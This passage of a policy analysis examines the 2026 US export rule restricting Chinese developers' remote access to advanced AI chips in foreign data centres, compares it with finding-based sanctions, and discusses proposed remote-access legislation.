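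A three-month delay matters in a fast-moving industry. But the threshold does much more to hinder the largest training runs, and companies that serve a model to millions of users, than to stop modest training.

Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily help. The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If the Osaka company had 400 H100s for L in Osaka and another 400 in Tokyo, and ran them as one system, the total would be:

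800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP

That total needs a licence, while two genuinely separate sites would each stay well below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm considers the threshold and the method of adding up sites key subjects for public comment.

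The control also applies after a chip's first sale. If the Osaka company buys its chips for Japanese customers and later switches 1,000 of them to L, the change of use can itself require a licence. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply, so the control still covers chips built into a Japanese server.

### The exemption for recommender systems

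Online shops and social media companies use systems that run on advanced chips to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted these "commercial recommender systems" because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large amount of ordinary business, particularly for Chinese companies with many users abroad.

The exemption may be hard to enforce, because the same H100 can rank videos and train a language model. To rely on it, the Osaka company would need to know what its customer is doing with the chips as well as who the customer is. It could limit the software the customer runs or watch for patterns typical of training, but either would give it a closer view of the customer's business than many cloud customers would accept. A company that runs a social network and also develops AI models would be tempted to describe some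 of its training as recommendation.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to covered companies before the rule was published have 90 days to get a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. A separate provision allows some shipments that were already in transit on 19 November, provided they arrive by 21 December.

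The 90-day provision is legally awkward. If the Osaka company installed its chips in 2025 and has rented them to L ever since, continuing the contract moves nothing across a border and changes neither the user nor the use. BIS would have to explain which export, re-export or transfer it was licensing. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

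The threatened penalty may matter more than the legal argument. A data centre that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions", which could end its supply of advanced American chips. This threat resembles the pressure Section 311 puts on foreign banks, because the Osaka company needs new Nvidia chips to keep up with competitors. If L provides 5% of its revenue, the company would probably lose less money by dropping L than by missing the next generation of chips.

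A data centre company is under less pressure if it has all the chips it needs, can buy Chinese ones or earns most of its income from L. It might keep L as a customer and accept the consequences.

### Can a Chinese company still rent chips inside the United States?

The new control very probably does not stop L from renting the same 1,000 H100s in Virginia. It applies when someone exports or re-exports chips, or transfers them "in-country", which in the export regulations means within a foreign country. A US provider that buys chips in the United States and installs them in Virginia does none of these things.

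A licence still requires one of the three events. The phrase "wherever located" in the rule could suggest otherwise, but it describes the data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also describes the control as covering "overseas data centers" and the goal as preventing misuse of computing power in "foreign data centers". Wiley's reading supports this, since the firm thinks the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud access without entirely overturning it.

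Other laws could still apply. A US provider cannot knowingly support certain weapons programmes or foreign military intelligence work, or serve a company whose property OFAC has blocked. It might also refuse to serve L to avoid political trouble. But if L is an ordinary commercial developer, neither the new rule nor the old chip controls appear to require a licence for the rental.

Oddly, BIS has tightened access to American chips in Osaka, where it has to work through foreign companies, but has largely left access alone in Virginia, where US companies must obey it. American investigators can demand records from a provider in Virginia, but without the reporting duty in Biden's order they may not know they have a reason to. The 2021 order covers US providers at home, but it would apply to L only if L were involved in hacking. The Remote Access Security Act could fill the gap because it defines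 remote access by the user's location relative to the chip, which can be in the United States.

### Five countries and a warning to the rest

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with someone else. Reports link Megaspeed of Singapore, one of the companies at the centre of US concern, to about $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to Johnson.

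Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this part of the rule if BIS receives certain reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A US cloud company can therefore supply its data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. It still needs a licence under § 744.24 if it plans to provide significant computing power there to L. Treasury has to consider whether a special measure would put US firms at a competitive disadvantage, but this exemption gives them an advantage.

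The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This requirement is lighter than Section 311's, under which Treasury must consult both the Secretary of State and the Attorney General before naming a country. Listing also has a narrower effect, because a newly listed country would need licences for advanced chips but its companies could keep their US bank and cloud accounts.

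BIS warns that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. This warning is the closest BIS comes to Section 311's treatment of countries. Commerce could also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily prohibit exports to them.

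Under this approach, the United States would judge a government partly by how well it polices companies on its territory, as it does in a Section 311 finding against a country. Malaysia, for example, could improve its position by inspecting data centres and prosecuting smugglers. But toleration is a vague standard, because US officials may struggle to distinguish a government that lacks inspectors from one that chooses not to inspect.

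The rule also makes it harder for chip factories and packaging companies to show that a customer's design is not an advanced AI chip, if the designer comes from a country that faces a licence requirement. This makes it harder for L to avoid Nvidia by having its own chip made abroad. Finally, the rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Licences instead of findings

The remote access rule and the cloud special measures both make companies refuse certain foreign customers, but they differ in how those customers are chosen. The table compares them with the Entity List, which has features of both.

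| | Cloud special measure | Entity List | § 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it affects | A named foreign person, or people in a named country | A named foreign company, organisation or person | Any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country |
| What officials must first conclude | That the target has a pattern of offering or obtaining US cloud services for hacking, or that the country has a significant number of offenders | That specific facts show a threat to US security or foreign policy interests | Nothing about the particular company |
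| What it restricts | Accounts with US cloud providers | Supplies of controlled goods | Supplies of advanced chips to data centres that serve the company above the threshold |
| Covers renting chips in the United States | Yes | No | Very probably not |
| How the target can regain access | Meet any conditions, or wait for the measure to end | A supplier's licence, or removal from the list | A supplier's or data centre's licence |
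| In force in December 2026 | No | Yes | Yes |

Under § 744.24, L faces the restriction from its first day in business. BIS does not have to discover that L is training a dangerous model, assemble evidence or publish a finding. This avoids the delay that makes special measures weak against hackers. Changing its name does not help L if its headquarters stay in Shanghai.

The drawback is that BIS treats all companies from the same country alike. A Chinese hospital group that wants 800 H100s abroad to study medical scans needs its data centre to have a licence, just as L does. BIS can approve the hospital group after case-by-case review, but the applicant must explain why the rental is safe. Under a special measure, the government must explain why the rental is unsafe before restricting it.

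The new threshold also fails to cover some companies because it depends on where they are headquartered. A London-based company that trained a model for the Chinese military would not meet the headquarters test unless it had a parent in a D:5 country. BIS could still use another control or put the company on the Entity List.

The two approaches also leave different decisions to private companies. Under a special measure, Commerce would publish the name R, and US providers would look for R. Under § 744.24, a server maker has to work out whether the Osaka company's customers include a Chinese company, perhaps through several layers of shell companies. The server maker is likely to be cautious, because a mistake could bring penalties, while a lost sale only reduces its profit.

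The rule also has a more secure legal basis than the 2021 order because it rests on the Export Control Reform Act, a permanent law, instead of an emergency that the president must renew each year. Johnson reported that Commerce used the Act to issue the rule without asking for comments first. The Act also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a data centre could not easily bring the kind of lawsuit that twice delayed the ban on FBME. It could still argue that BIS had exceeded its powers, most naturally by challenging the 90-day provision.

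### Treasury's part in the rule

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, with writing the rule and directing work on it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

The rule's text gives little support for seeing it as a version of the banking model, even though Treasury also runs Section 311. It has no finding, no list of factors and no choice between measures, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls" on chips. Treasury's experience may have encouraged the threats against foreign data centres and tolerant countries, but BIS had used the Entity List to pressure foreign companies for years.

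BIS staff have to answer suppliers' questions and decide on licences under a rule that, unusually, other departments wrote. If those departments disagree about what counts as a linked data centre, companies could wait a long time for a clear answer.

### Early reactions

The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, so industry has yet to submit most of its formal comments. Morrison Foerster told clients that some of the changes were generally expected, but that others were unexpected and would have major implications for a broad range of industries. The firm suggested that companies consider raising concerns directly with the government or through trade associations.

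Investors and suppliers have moved faster. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that both were holding back from anything connected with China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business could return once BIS grants licences, so the figure measures disruption in the rule's first weeks rather than its final cost.

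SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models in China and running them in foreign data centres. That alone would not avoid the rule, because BIS wrote it to cover computing power for "training or running" advanced models. A developer with many users abroad would still need a licence above the threshold. It could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its users over several small, unconnected data centres. This is much easier for answering questions than for training, because each question can go to a different machine.

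More training in China would also increase the demand for smuggled chips. According to SemiAnalysis's data, restricted Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power in total have already ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is about a million chips. The estimate is uncertain, but even a tenth of that would be more than 130 times the threshold of 758 H100s at which a foreign data centre now needs a licence to serve L.

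## What a finding-based measure could add to AI compute controls

A special measure for AI would restrict a company because of what it has done rather than where it is based. Congress or the president would have to create one, because the 2021 order covers only hacking. The hypothetical case below compares such a measure with two tools that US officials already have.

### A data centre near Kuala Lumpur

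M, a Malaysian company, runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. In 2025 it bought 6,000 H100s, which did not need a US licence at the time. L, the Shanghai developer, is now on the Entity List and secretly controls three companies registered in Singapore. On 1 February 2027 each starts a 90-day rental of 2,000 of M's chips. L's engineers in Shanghai use all 6,000 to train one large language model. M's sales staff notice that the three customers share an address and a technical contact, but ask no questions.

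The chips have a combined TPP of almost 95 million, about eight times the threshold in the 2026 rule. M also has honest customers, some of them American, and it has ordered newer chips from Nvidia.

For the special measure, suppose Congress has let Commerce make findings about foreign data centres, with Section 311 as the model.

| | Special measure | Export licence requirement | Blocking sanction |
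|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | M's US suppliers and cloud providers | M, and any chip supplier that knows about L | Americans and US companies, which must freeze M's property and stop dealing with it |
| What officials must show | Reasonable grounds to conclude that M meets the legal test, such as a pattern of renting to restricted firms through fronts | Nothing before the requirement applies; to punish M, that it knew about L or avoided finding out | That M meets the criteria in a sanctions order |
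| How fast it applies | Weeks for a reporting order, months for a ban | At once: M needed a licence on 1 February | On the day OFAC announces it |
| How M can get out of it | Show Commerce that it has dropped L and now checks who owns its customers | Drop L or get a licence; if M is on the Entity List too, persuade a committee of agencies to remove it | Petition OFAC with evidence that it made a mistake or that M has changed |

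Suppose US officials learn about L on 1 March. If Commerce took two months to gather evidence and consult other agencies, it would publish its finding on 1 May, the day the rentals end. If US companies then had 30 days to comply, as they originally did in the MEXC case, a ban would start a month after L finished training.

The licence requirement applies without a finding, so BIS could act in March. BIS could tell M that M was breaking the rule and warn Nvidia not to ship the new chips.

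OFAC could also act quickly, but only if an existing sanctions order covered M's conduct. An order against weapons proliferation might be enough if L worked on missiles, but OFAC would probably need a new order if L were doing ordinary commercial training. Blocking M would also do the most damage to others. Its American customers could lose access to their own data unless OFAC licensed them to retrieve it, and M's banks would probably stop serving M.

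None of the three tools lets US officials turn off M's chips, which are in Malaysia and belong to M. The officials can only give M reasons to stop, such as the loss of future chips or of its bank accounts.

A special measure would be much more effective if L's companies were renting from a US cloud provider. Commerce could order the provider to close the accounts, and the training would stop within minutes. Egan and Heim (2023) stressed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a supplier cannot take back an exported chip.

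### Acting against one operator

A finding would let Commerce restrict M without restricting its Malaysian competitors, which all need licences for new advanced chips under the 2026 rule. M could also end the restriction by changing its behaviour, which would give it a reason to cooperate. This only works if officials lift measures when conduct improves, so an automatic expiry date would help.

Commerce could also start by asking for information. On 1 March it might know only that three small companies in Singapore were renting a surprising number of chips. It could let US suppliers keep serving M on condition that M handed over its billing records. For the full 90 days, these would show:

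6,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 12,960,000 chip-hours

That is more than four times what DeepSeek used to train V3. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how to estimate total computing from such records by multiplying the chips' top speed by the time in use and by the share of that speed they actually achieve. It calculates that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so L could perform roughly 10²⁵ with M's chips.

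Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably also use data they already had to tell large-scale training from other heavy use. Billing records and usage patterns would be enough to separate L's companies from a hospital or a small online shop, although a provider would need to see L's code or data to check what L trained on or whether L tested the model for dangerous abilities.

### Why L cannot move as easily as a hacker

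Unlike a hacker, L needs thousands of advanced chips, preferably in one place with fast connections between them. In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that customers had to request large numbers of chips in advance because they were so scarce. Contracts worth tens of millions of dollars also usually involved negotiations with a sales team. If M charged $2 per chip per hour, L's contracts would be worth about $26 million, so M's managers would have had many chances to ask who was paying.

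If M cut L off during training, L could resume elsewhere from a saved copy of the model, but finding another 6,000 linked chips could take months.

L might still have many other places to look for computing power. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief on the bill to control remote access, cites reports that China could be renting computing power equal to 670,000 H100s, which would increase its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. M's 6,000 chips are less than 1% of the rented amount. Commerce would need findings against many operators, or a few findings that deterred the rest, to reduce China's total access by much.

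### Early proposals based on banking

Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 that US cloud providers check their largest AI customers much as banks check theirs. Providers would identify these customers' owners and directors, keep records, and report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding and large data transfers to a country of concern, both of which might have exposed L's companies.

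Beyond reporting, the proposal would let the government order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the scheme's rules, and would require providers to have a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because they thought it would take business from US companies and encourage China to build its own alternatives.

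One proposal would have started with customers using about as much computing power as the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, had required. Only a handful of developers would have met that threshold, so the scheme would have been far cheaper than its banking equivalent. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022.

The banking precedent also suggests that reporting rules may fail without enforcement. US regulators did little to enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and many banks ignored them. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

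Heim and colleagues developed the idea in March 2024, after the Biden administration had proposed identity checks and training reports. They wanted the government to be able to halt training runs by both American and foreign developers, which the special measures for hacking did not allow. This power could form part of a system of licences and risk assessments, with a right to appeal and a chance to correct problems.

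### Bills that would let Commerce deny access

The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce refuse access, because a foreign customer could need a licence to use controlled chips remotely. The House passed its version 369 to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Both versions require a determination by the Commerce Secretary about the use of a controlled item, such as an H100, rather than the record of a named company. Commerce could therefore write a general licensing rule without making a finding about M or L.

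The House and Senate versions set very different tests. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), requires only that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, and the power covers any foreign person. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) requires that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk". It covers only governments, companies and people connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and the power would end after ten years.

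During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner said the power applied only to people from those four countries. His description fits the Senate text but not the one the House was about to pass.

Either version could cover L's rental even though the chips were already in Malaysia. L might avoid both by flying its engineers to Kuala Lumpur, because both apply to remote access, which means using a chip from somewhere else. The Senate version is also limited to infrastructure as a service. IAPS wants to add managed platforms, on which a customer can train a model without controlling the underlying machines.

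A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, comes closer to Section 311. The draft, dated 11 January (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would make US cloud providers verify foreign customers and tell intelligence agencies about those linked to certain foreign entities. If the Commerce Secretary made an "affirmative determination" against a customer from one of those entities, Commerce would have to ban the customer from the service.

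The draft's title refers to training AI models, but the ban depends on whether the customer used the service for hacking, so it would not apply to L's training. The draft also covers only US providers, so it would not affect M's own chips. It contains no factors for the decision, no milder measures and no way to appeal.

### A bill for voluntary reports

In June 2026, Rep. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Gottheimer's office. Providers currently take a legal risk when they report a suspicious customer, because they generally cannot give customers' records or content to the government.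 The press release does not describe any power to deny access.

There are conflicting accounts of the bill. *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips*, in the Ripon Advance, reported that the bill would require identity checks, and Moolenaar made a similar claim in the press release. The article's description closely matches the title of Gottheimer's January draft, so it may be based on that older text.

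Voluntary reports could help Commerce find customers like L on American servers. They would probably do little about M, a foreign company with a $26 million incentive not to report.

### No agreed test for harmful training

Money laundering involves the proceeds of crime, so FinCEN can point to the theft or drug sale behind a payment. Training a language model is usually legal, and both a hospital and an army might use the same model, so officials would have to decide which training was harmful enough to justify a finding.

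The Senate bill gives three examples of dangerous models: those that make weapons of mass destruction much easier to obtain, automatically find and exploit weaknesses in many computer systems, or use deception to escape human control. These examples describe what a finished model can do. On 1 March, L's model is only a month into training, and even L may not know whether it will have any of these abilities.

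The Senate's requirement that a risk be "demonstrated" could delay action until the model exists. The House wording allows earlier action, but almost any capable model "could pose" a serious risk.

Computing power is easier to measure, but it is an unreliable guide to harm. Egan and Heim acknowledged that some specialised models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing huge amounts of it. A finding based on computing power alone could cover a harmless language model and miss a dangerous biology model.

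### Discretion over ordinary services

A vague test would give Commerce wide freedom to choose its targets. IAPS, which supports giving Commerce power over remote access, warns that broad wording could give the executive branch "sweeping authority over ordinary software services". The House bill appears to cover finished online services, so Commerce might use it to restrict access to American AI models as well as chips.

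Commerce has already restricted AI models under existing powers. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence, and it was unclear whether they covered people who used the models online without receiving a copy. Anthropic shut off access. A finding would at least require Commerce to publish its reasons, but this would only weakly limit Commerce if the law did not define the harm.

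### Shell companies and split orders

Even if M changed its name, its data centre would be easier to recognise than a hacker, because 6,000 chips need a building and a large power supply. L's companies are a harder problem, because L can replace them in a few days and approach another operator.

L could also divide its order among nine unconnected data centres, renting 700 H100s from each to stay below the 2026 threshold. Egan and Heim compared this to "structuring", in which bank customers split up cash transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting threshold. They suggested that providers share information about large customers, and that the government explain how to do this without breaking competition law. Foreign operators such as M would have little reason to share this information.

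### The diplomatic cost

BIS can refuse a licence without publicly accusing M of anything. If the US government published a finding, it would be publicly accusing a Malaysian company of helping a restricted Chinese firm, and Malaysia's government might take that as criticism of its own regulators. When comments on the 2024 proposed rule closed, an article in Lawfare warned that even customer checks could raise concerns among allies and adversaries about privacy, dependence on American technology companies and the reach of US law.

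Cooperation may also be harder than in banking. Heim and colleagues proposed an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global rules on money laundering. But they noted that most governments share an interest in stopping organised crime and terrorist finance, while some may offer looser AI rules to attract investment. The United States could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopted the checks, but this might hurt American chip companies and would work only while the United States and its allies stayed ahead in chip technology.

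### Judging the operator instead of the model

Congress could avoid part of the dispute over harmful training by basing findings on the conduct of the data centre's operator. The test could be whether the operator had repeatedly rented large amounts of computing power to companies under US export restrictions while ignoring signs that its customers were fronts. Commerce could investigate this before training finished, without predicting the model's capabilities.

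M would probably meet this test if it had done the same thing before, but a company that L had deceived with convincing documents would not. The test would still depend on whether US officials had put the right developers on the Entity List, and Malaysia might not accept their judgement.
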